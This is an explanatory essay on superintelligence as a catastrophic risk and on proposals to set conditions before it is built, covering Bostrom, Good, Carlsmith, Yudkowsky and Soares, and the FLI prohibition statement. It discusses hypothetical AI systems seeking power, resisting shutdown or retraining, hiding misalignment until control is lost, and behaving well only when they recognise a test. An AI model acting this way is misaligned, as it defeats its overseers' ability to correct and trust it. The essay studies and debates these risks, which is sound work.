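# Superintelligence as a catastrophic risk: the case for guiding its development in advance, and the conditions proposed

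## What superintelligence is, and what guiding it in advance means

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Many researchers, campaigners, company heads and legislators believe that someone may build it soon, that the result could be an irreversible catastrophe, and that certain safeguards must therefore exist first. People disagree sharply about which safeguards are needed and whether development must wait for them.

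### The terms

Most writers take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier wording, on the website Edge, makes the comparison with the best human brains, so outperforming the average person is not enough. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify either, because it can only play chess. The definition allows for several kinds of superintelligence. One might reason much as people do, but thousands of times faster; it might consist of a great many ordinary minds that coordinate very well; or it might think better than any person in some way that speed and numbers cannot provide. It need not be conscious or have any particular goals. Laws and campaigns have since adopted their own definitions,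 which differ from Bostrom's and from one another.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Today's outperform specialists at some tasks and make elementary mistakes at others. People disagree about whether the best of them already amount to AGI, but none surpasses the best humans at virtually everything, so none is superintelligent.

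The distance between AGI and superintelligence is uncertain, but Bostrom thinks it is small. In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Amara transcript), he draws a scale of intelligence that runs from zero through mouse and chimpanzee, with the village idiot and the physicist Ed Witten almost side by side at the far end. He suggests that an AI that reaches the village idiot's level will pass Witten's moments later. The scale is more an illustration than an argument, but he supports it with some physics. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor runs at billions of cycles per second, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

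The same talk describes a change in how people build AI systems, and much of the present worry depends on it. Programmers once wrote knowledge into an AI item by item and got out roughly what they had put in. Now they write an algorithm that learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, the algorithm starts with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. It has the network guess the next fragment of a text, adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The final numbers are the model. No engineer chose them and they aren't labeled, so researchers can inspect every one and still not be able to say why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers have made some progress in tracing what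 parts of a network do, but developers still learn what a model will do mainly by trying it out.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Testing gives only partial assurance of this because, as Bostrom says in the Amara transcript, the system's aims have to match ours in every novel situation it might meet, not just in the familiar ones where we can check. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Either failure can occur without the other. A misaligned system may do only limited harm if people can still switch it off, but could do much more if they can't. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Many people expect this process to take AI quickly from the human level to far beyond it.

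A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. It is existential if the harm would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which treats the two World Wars and the Black Death as less than existential because humanity recovered from them. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the threshold needlessly high and so downgrades disasters that would cause mass suffering across the planet. The objection has some force as a point about priorities, but the distinction still matters for deciding when to act, because survivors of a non-existential catastrophe can change the rules afterward.

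### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

Before computers existed, when machines had power but could not think, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that they might take over. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing as expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Turing offered this as a forecast. Norbert Wiener more clearly demanded that people act beforehand. He was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

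Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine can produce things no one put into it, and that its makers therefore cannot always step in and change its course. His example was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener argued that the designer of such a machine loses an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. Machines also work so fast that people may understand what one is doing only when it is too late to act, even if they could work it out in principle. He compared this to the owner of an automatic bottle factory who goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months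 earlier. Wiener concluded that, to avoid disaster, our understanding of machines must develop at the same pace as their performance.

Wiener drew from this the sentence that later writers on AI risk quote most. If we use a machine whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, he wrote, we need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want, and not a showy imitation of it. This requirement matters only where correction would come too late, because people who can see what a machine is doing and stop it can correct a badly chosen purpose as they go. Much of today's disagreement is about whether advanced AI will allow such correction. Wiener kept returning to the problem, and in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which The Marginalian (2019) excerpts, he worried about handing decisions to a machine of which we must ask the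 right questions in advance.

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, observed in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

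The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A writer for Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage almost always omit that condition. They also omit the paper's first sentence, which states that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. Good put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard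 Keynes, but conceded that the value could be positive or negative.

Good's plan was to build the machine and then ask it how to control it. But a machine that answers honestly and completely is already under control in the respect that matters, so the plan assumes a good part of what it is meant to deliver. Five years earlier, Wiener had doubted that anyone could have a machine that was both intelligent and subservient. Slaveholders, he wrote, had wanted both qualities in their slaves, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Good was wrong about 1978, and wrong again in thinking it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that *Technological Singularity* reproduces. Those errors are a good reason to be wary of anyone's timetable, but they don't affect his conditional claim about what would happen if someone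 did build the machine.

Bostrom reversed Good's order, arguing that we should work out how to control a superintelligence before building one. As Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* summarizes his argument, a superintelligence would resist attempts to change its final goals once it was running, so its makers would get only one chance to choose them well. In the talk that Amara transcribes, he warns that somebody might work out how to make a superintelligence without having worked out how to make it safe, so he advises solving the control problem in advance. Like Good, he would use the machine's own intelligence, in his case to learn what people value, but its designers must build in the motive to do so from the start. His followers sometimes forget his caveat that some elements of the solution may have to wait until the details of the machine's architecture are known.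 He claims only that the more we solve beforehand, the better the odds. In 2016 he told the Financial Times, for its article *Artificial intelligence*, that it would be a tragedy if superintelligence were never developed.

### Three senses of "in advance"

People who agree that superintelligence needs guiding in advance may still be asking for quite different things.

Some mean that scientists should learn how to align and control very capable systems before anyone has one, and that governments and companies should fund this research. Wiener's remark about understanding and most of Bostrom's advice use this sense. It is the mildest of the demands because it does not require developers to wait. Bostrom once doubted that much more was possible. In a 2002 paper, he judged that probably nobody could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He instead recommended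 slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

A stronger demand is that governments, companies, or both agree on the rules first. The rules might cover who may build the most capable systems, how they must secure them, who may inspect the work, and what no one may do. Good's wish to put his oracle under the United Nations was an early and rather casual proposal of this sort. Development can continue under such rules as long as developers follow them, but a developer could follow every rule without having shown that the eventual machine will be safe.

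The most demanding version bars a developer from proceeding until it has met a stated precondition, such as evidence of safety that independent experts accept. Under the other two arrangements, a developer may proceed unless someone finds a reason to stop it. A ban that lasts until the precondition is met is a conditional prohibition, which differs from both a permanent ban and a pause of fixed length. If the evidence never comes, the ban stays in force indefinitely. Bostrom's caveat is a particular problem for this version. If part of the control problem cannot be solved before the architecture is known, a regulator who requires complete proof of safety before any building begins may be asking for something impossible.

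All of these depart from the way societies usually deal with new technology, which is to let people use it, see what goes wrong and then legislate. Even rules that now demand proof beforehand tend to have begun this way. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Congress imposed that requirement after a poisonous elixir killed about a hundred people in 1937. The advantages of waiting are that regulators learn what the real dangers are, which are often not the ones people feared, and avoid banning useful things on a guess.

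Trial and error works only when people survive their mistakes and the mistakes are small enough to learn from. Bostrom argued in 2002 that our habits for handling risk come from long experience of this kind with hazards such as car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics, and that the method fails against a disaster that allows no second attempt. Wiener had earlier seen the same difficulty with a learning machine that might one day direct a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough of them to teach it anything. It would have to train on war games, and if the scoring did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

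Experience could also mislead. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes a future in which driverless trucks and military drones occasionally have fatal accidents. Engineers make the systems smarter, and the accidents decline. Everyone concludes from sound statistics that smarter AI is safer. The rule then fails when a system becomes so capable that no one can correct its mistakes or its aims. The story shows only that a good safety record is compatible with great danger, and a skeptic can fairly ask what record, if any, would be reassuring. But a skeptic who relies on learning from accidents is also assuming that the accidents of weak systems resemble those of strong ones.

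### Who is building it, and who objects

For most of the time that people have discussed superintelligence, no one was seriously trying to build it, but companies now are. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they believed might arrive in less than ten years. Sutskever left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only aim is to build safe superintelligence. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In October of that year hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and former national security officials, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban its development in the United States until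 a new federal department could oversee the work.

People who want preconditions for developing superintelligence disagree about how strict they should be. Some want to prohibit it until experts agree that it is safe and the public consents. Others favor pacing, which means letting development continue at a controlled speed so that safeguards can keep up. Others favor shared principles, along with red lines, meaning particular capabilities or uses that everyone agrees to forbid. Opponents of preconditions also disagree with one another. Some regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope with it. Others accept that AI may be transformative but conclude that delay would be too harmful, because AI might have saved lives in the meantime and rivals would get ahead. Still others think the warnings themselves do harm, however AI turns out.

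## Why catastrophe is argued to be the default outcome

People who want preconditions for superintelligence mostly rely on an argument that it would bring catastrophe by default. "By default" means unless developers first solve some hard problems, so the argument doesn't make catastrophe inevitable. Most versions of it share six premises:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Its goals need not be good ones, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
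3. Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Present training methods do not reliably instill the goals that developers intend.
5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could overpower human opposition.
6. Humanity could not recover from the first such failure.

A goal here is an outcome that a system's choices reliably steer toward. The system doesn't have to feel anything about that outcome, so a chess program has the goal of checkmate.

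Several writers developed the argument. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom added in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he combined these ideas with an account of how a machine might gain a decisive advantage over humanity, in a chapter on whether the default outcome is doom. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assert the whole argument with near certainty for superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

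*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recasts the book as a kind of safety case. A safety case is normally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This one concludes that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe for civilization, which requires four claims to all be true: superintelligence is reachable, it would be unaligned, it would overpower us, and the result would be irreversible. Barrett and colleagues call this a simplified interpretation. They wrote it to test a method for checking whether officials understand the decisions they make about AI, and it also makes the book's weak points easier to find.

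### Reaching superintelligence

The argument that superintelligence is possible starts from the limits of the brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds to Bostrom's points about speed and size. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts and that its signals travel at hundreds of meters a second, about a million times slower than optical signals. Programs are also far easier to copy and edit than brains. Carlsmith infers that minds much better than ours are very likely possible.

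That is hard to dispute, but it does not show that present methods lead to such a mind. Barrett and colleagues therefore separate the claim that capability rises with computing power and training data from the claim that no barrier stops the rise short of superintelligence. They regard the first claim as a simplification that has been true enough so far but may not remain so.

Good's intelligence explosion would make the last stretch very quick. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Growth can keep accelerating only if improvements don't become much harder to find, and he thinks they usually do, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists have estimated that maintaining the usual rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up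 a whole process however fast the other steps become, and that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance.

Defenders of the explosion hypothesis reply that AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones, which might more than make up for the harder problems. Nobody has settled which effect would be stronger, and people also dispute what the measured speed of recent progress implies. But the case for catastrophe does not require an explosion. Carlsmith puts little weight on one, because AI that improves gradually could still become powerful enough to be dangerous. Gradual improvement would give people more time to notice and correct problems, so Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that failure is irreversible more than the claim that superintelligence is reachable.

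### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can apply to any end. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

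Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it would need to fully understand what is right. He is replying to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. He allows that moral facts may exist, and that anyone who fully understood them might act on them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but his indifference doesn't make him bad at planning.

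In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the claim that superintelligence will escape control assumes general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The claim that it could have any goal assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal without questioning it. If the premises use the word differently, the conclusion does not follow. A program that is only good at chess knows nothing of the world beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo that can realize this, and can even think of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning. They ask why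 it could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. People have such thoughts and sometimes change their goals because of them.

The best reply is that a system could question its goals and still keep them. Any system that considers changing its goals has to judge the change by its present goals, because it has no other standard. A system that cares only about winning at Go would expect to win less if it cared about other things, so it would have a reason not to change. It might understand human morality very well without being motivated by it. Carlsmith similarly argues that a program whose goal is to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

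Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and say that the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation needs its own defense. This is a fair point, since human goals do sometimes change on reflection. But machines' ability to reflect would protect us only if it reliably led them to goals that include our survival, and Müller and Cannon do not show that it would. They even see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

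*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the separate complaint that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that bad goals are possible and then rely on the stronger claim that they are likely. The complaint is fair against anyone who argues from orthogonality alone, because the thesis concerns only possibility. Armstrong defends a still narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. This is much less obvious for language models, because their developers do not write in a goal and the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Any claim that bad goals are likely has to rest on how training works.

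### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro argued that an AI with harmless goals could still cause harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, by which he meant that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but they do it because it averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want.

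Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, and he lists five things that would help with almost any final goal. One is survival, because a system that no longer exists usually cannot advance its goal. Another is keeping the goal itself, because a system with a new goal would stop working toward the old one. The others are better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal might not limit what a system does. Suppose its only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could make them, check that they meet the specification, build equipment to check again, and go on checking, since each test slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and consumes the Earth to build computers that would help.

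A system that seeks power could have reason to harm people without hating them, because they might try to shut it down and they use land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses. Carlsmith contrasts this with an ordinary industrial accident. A power-seeking system would try to spread and would respond intelligently to the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does neither.

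Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than many people who repeat it. A system that can rely on expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent. The sea squirt larva even digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs after attaching itself to a rock. Nor would every system seek unlimited resources, since gathering them may not be worth the effort for a system that can't do so easily. His strongest claims about resources concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he admits that nobody fully understands how rivals would affect these claims.

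In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He asked which choices would tend to be rational for an agent whose desires were set by chance. He found a bias toward choices that leave less to luck, keep the agent's present desires, or leave more options open later. He found no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Thorstad has criticized mathematical theorems offered as evidence that AI systems will seek power. He stresses that something can be useful to many agents without their pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money, for example, is useful for almost any purpose, but most people stop well short of trying to get all of it.

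These objections show that instrumental convergence is a matter of degree. Defenders can answer that developers do not choose goals at random. Companies want systems that can carry out long, ambitious projects with little supervision, and money, computing power and continued operation help most with such projects. Gallow's own results should also worry anyone who plans to correct a system later, because a system with even a mild reason to keep its goals and options has a mild reason to resist retraining. Nobody has shown how strong that reason would be compared with the system's other reasons, including any its developers trained into it.

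### Training and its limits

Training may not give a system the goals its developers intended, because it rewards behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the program often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skillfully as before. It had learned to run to the place where the coin had always been. Barrett and colleagues list such experiments among the evidence for the book's argument, but note that the programs were narrow and that researchers dispute whether the result extends to large language models.

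Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same lesson from evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate food rich in energy, and humans ended up liking sweet things and inventing sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect the goals of a superintelligence to be related to its training in some equally unpredictable way, and think it vanishingly unlikely that those goals would match human values. Even without hostility, a superintelligence that was indifferent to us would kill us if it wanted the resources we live on. But the analogy leaves out an important difference, which is that developers, unlike evolution, have a plan for what a model should want and can examine it, alter its training and try again.

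Carlsmith asks whether safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to use, and he puts the probability at 40%. He thinks training against any power-seeking people can observe might do much to make systems safe. Ordinary testing should expose many faults, and a company that sells dangerous systems has to worry about lawsuits and regulators. But a company might misjudge a very profitable system, or release one it distrusts because a competitor is about to do the same. A system might also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. This requires it to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats as a separate step in the argument. Researchers have found signs of this awareness in current models.

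### Overpowering people, with no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain why they expect a superintelligence to win. Someone who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be confident of losing but can't predict how, because predicting its moves would take a player as good as Stockfish. They argue that our inability to describe how a superintelligence would defeat us is likewise no reassurance. This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed story, but it does not establish who would win. Chess players start with equal forces, and Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and a pawn. An AI would start without factories, soldiers or legal rights and would have to acquire them, or the use of them, from people.

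Another common comparison is with the animals that people dominate. Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* describes developers as learning to build something like a second advanced species. His full report warns against relying too heavily on such comparisons. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of human power comes from accumulated culture and cooperation, but an AI that has learned from humanity's written record and runs in a great many copies could have much of both from the start.

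As Wiener and Bostrom saw, trial and error fails against a disaster that allows no second attempt. It is therefore not enough for developers to watch a superintelligent machine closely and correct its faults as they appear. The safeguards have to work the first time, so people must develop them before the machine exists.

Barrett and colleagues find two claims inside this premise. The first, that nobody can try again after extinction, is hardly controversial. The dispute is mostly about the second, that a misaligned system would hide its misalignment until people had already lost control, leaving them no usable warning. Developers can make many mistakes with systems too weak to overpower anyone, and learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny this, but they expect some of the lessons to fail the first time developers rely on them with a system strong enough to overpower people. Carlsmith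 expects a good number of warning shots before then, meaning failures bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. He is less confident that everyone would respond adequately, because the people able to deploy such systems will vary greatly in caution.

Even if the argument for irreversibility is sound, it does not establish which safeguards to demand. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty against developing superintelligence, similar to the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. Barrett and colleagues observe that this proposal needs two further claims that Yudkowsky and Soares defend far less fully in their book: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that nations must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues also place superintelligence in the least testable of their four classes of system, because it has no predecessors and no mature theory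 describes it. Reviewers can assess the reasoning but cannot check it against experience. For hard-to-test systems in general, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as deploying gradually. That is good advice as long as people would survive a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people would not survive one past a certain point, and that nobody knows where that point is.

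### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith is unusual in assigning a probability to each of his six premises, which overlap with those above but do not match them one for one. His premises concern systems that can make and carry out plans, that understand how power over people would help, and that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Such systems need not be superintelligent. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them.

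| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialized tools may do the work instead |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Warning shots may prompt a response in time |
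| The damage grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | People may still bring the problem under control |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future those systems create may be a good one |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. The original 5% accounts for the chance that nobody manages to build such systems by 2070. Anyone deciding what to require of a developer who can build them should exclude that chance, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 8%.

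The result depends heavily on the two figures of 40%. Someone who thinks that safety will be very hard and that disasters will usually escalate might double both and get about 21%, while someone who sets both at 10% would get about 0.3%. No experiment could settle which of them is right. Carlsmith's own low and high figures give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations are on his mind. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reports that he chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then thought should be nearer 4%. He was somewhat more hopeful about remedies than Carlsmith, but he regarded the difference as tiny compared with the uncertainty.

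A standard objection to this method is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the total too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the answer even when the facts have not changed. Someone who never goes above 90% can give a six-step argument at most 53%, and at most 35% after splitting the same argument into ten steps. People also find it hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. If safety has proved very hard and companies are tempted to deploy the systems anyway, a serious failure becomes much more likely than it seems today, and readers may not adjust enough. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

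Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible and that his total leaves out some routes to catastrophe. But he replies that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events really do require many conditions. As a check, he compressed his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also come to about 5%. The agreement is not very strong evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also has reasons to think his estimate may be too high. He suspects that visions of the future this specific generally turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with most often already worry about it.

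Five percent is far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, who would put most of the later steps close to 100% for any superintelligence built with current techniques, but it is still very high for a danger of this size. No aviation authority would certify an airliner with a 5% chance of killing everyone on board. People can therefore argue for some kind of precondition with far less confidence than the book's title expresses, though the case for a particular one also depends on its drawbacks and on whether it would work.

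### Slower routes to the same end

Carlsmith's figures cover only catastrophes that involve a machine seeking power, so they exclude those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing similarly omits the use of AI to make biological weapons and a slow disempowerment in which institutions lose their real function.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe that slow process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to keep those people reasonably content. If AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Similarly, rulers of states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often treat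 them worse.

This can happen without any machine rebelling, through choices that may each be sensible. A company may replace its staff because its competitors have replaced theirs, and a ministry may leave decisions to software because the software is quicker. The effects can also reinforce one another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers lobby a government that has stopped relying on workers' taxes.

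This route does not depend on orthogonality or instrumental convergence, and it could occur even if every system did what its owner intended. It is doubtful that the loss of influence would be irreversible, because people would have several decades in which to object and would begin with votes, property and the law on their side. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would also lose the means of objecting, and that any country or company that held back would fall behind its competitors. If they are right, requiring developers to show that each new system is safe would not be enough, because every system could pass while people went on losing control of the institutions that used these systems.

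## The case for prohibition until experts agree and the public consents

If humanity would get no second try after a failed superintelligence, an obvious precaution is not to build one until there is good reason to expect success. The best-known demand for this is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched on October 22, 2025.

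The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that nobody may lift before scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports its development. Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the ban in place, and the wording does not oblige anyone to lift it once both conditions are met. Because scientists must agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be, the first condition is partly a judgment about how companies and governments will behave.

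The first signatories listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the current version of FLI's announcement, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who once advised Donald Trump, also signed. So did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and five Nobel laureates. In *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list shows that people across parties and professions share the worry. It is much weaker evidence that a ban is wise, since many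 signatories have no special knowledge of AI and the experts who signed were self-selected.

In March 2023, FLI had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 33,700 people signed the letter, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. No leading developer paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own new AI company within four months. The letter did bring the subject to wide attention. Two months later, the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit them to stop anything.

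The letter gave a minimum length for the pause but no explicit test for ending it. The Statement instead sets tests that must be met before the prohibition ends, however long that takes. It also applies to a kind of system that nobody has built, whereas the letter set its limit at the best model of the day. This makes the Statement easier to sign, because it requires little of the people who use or sell today's AI. But someone must later work out how to recognize the prohibited system before it exists, and who decides that the tests have been met.

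### The burden of proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed both documents. In FLI's announcement, he says the Statement would require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

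The disagreement is about whether developers should be allowed to proceed when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Builders of new technologies usually are, but Russell wants AI developers to have to show that a system is safe first. Drug companies already work under a rule of this kind, as do nuclear plant operators, who must satisfy a regulator before switching on a reactor.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the builder. A company would keep much of the profit from a success but share the losses from a catastrophe with eight billion other people, so it is likely to accept more risk than they would. It also knows its own systems better than any outsider. Finally, extinction is irreversible, while governments can lift a ban that proves unnecessary. Opponents answer that an unnecessary ban would also do irreversible harm, because the lost years could not be recovered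 and people might die whom better medicine would have saved.

The comparison with drugs is loose. A drug company may invent and test a compound before showing that it is safe, but may not sell it until then, whereas the Statement would stop development itself. Its supporters can reply that the line between testing and release means little for a system that might escape during testing, and that nuclear reactors are a better comparison because even building one requires permission. But regulators can license a reactor because engineers understand the physics and have experience with earlier ones. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence, and it may be impossible to get without building something close to what the Statement would prohibit.

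Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, treats this ignorance as the main reason for a ban. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he argues that no technical solution is in sight for keeping control of machines far more capable than people. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that we understand maybe three percent of what happens inside AI models. Miotti adds that even if someone solved the problem tomorrow, nothing would oblige a rival company or country to use the solution. He wants the ban to be international because he thinks only a rule that binds even the most careless developer would protect everyone.

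Governments can currently see who is training the largest systems because training takes specialized chips and data centers that use as much power as small cities. He expects better algorithms and hardware to shrink these requirements, perhaps within a few years, until nobody can monitor training, so he wants a ban soon. If he is right, a ban would work only while monitoring is possible, and someone would have to solve the problem in that time.

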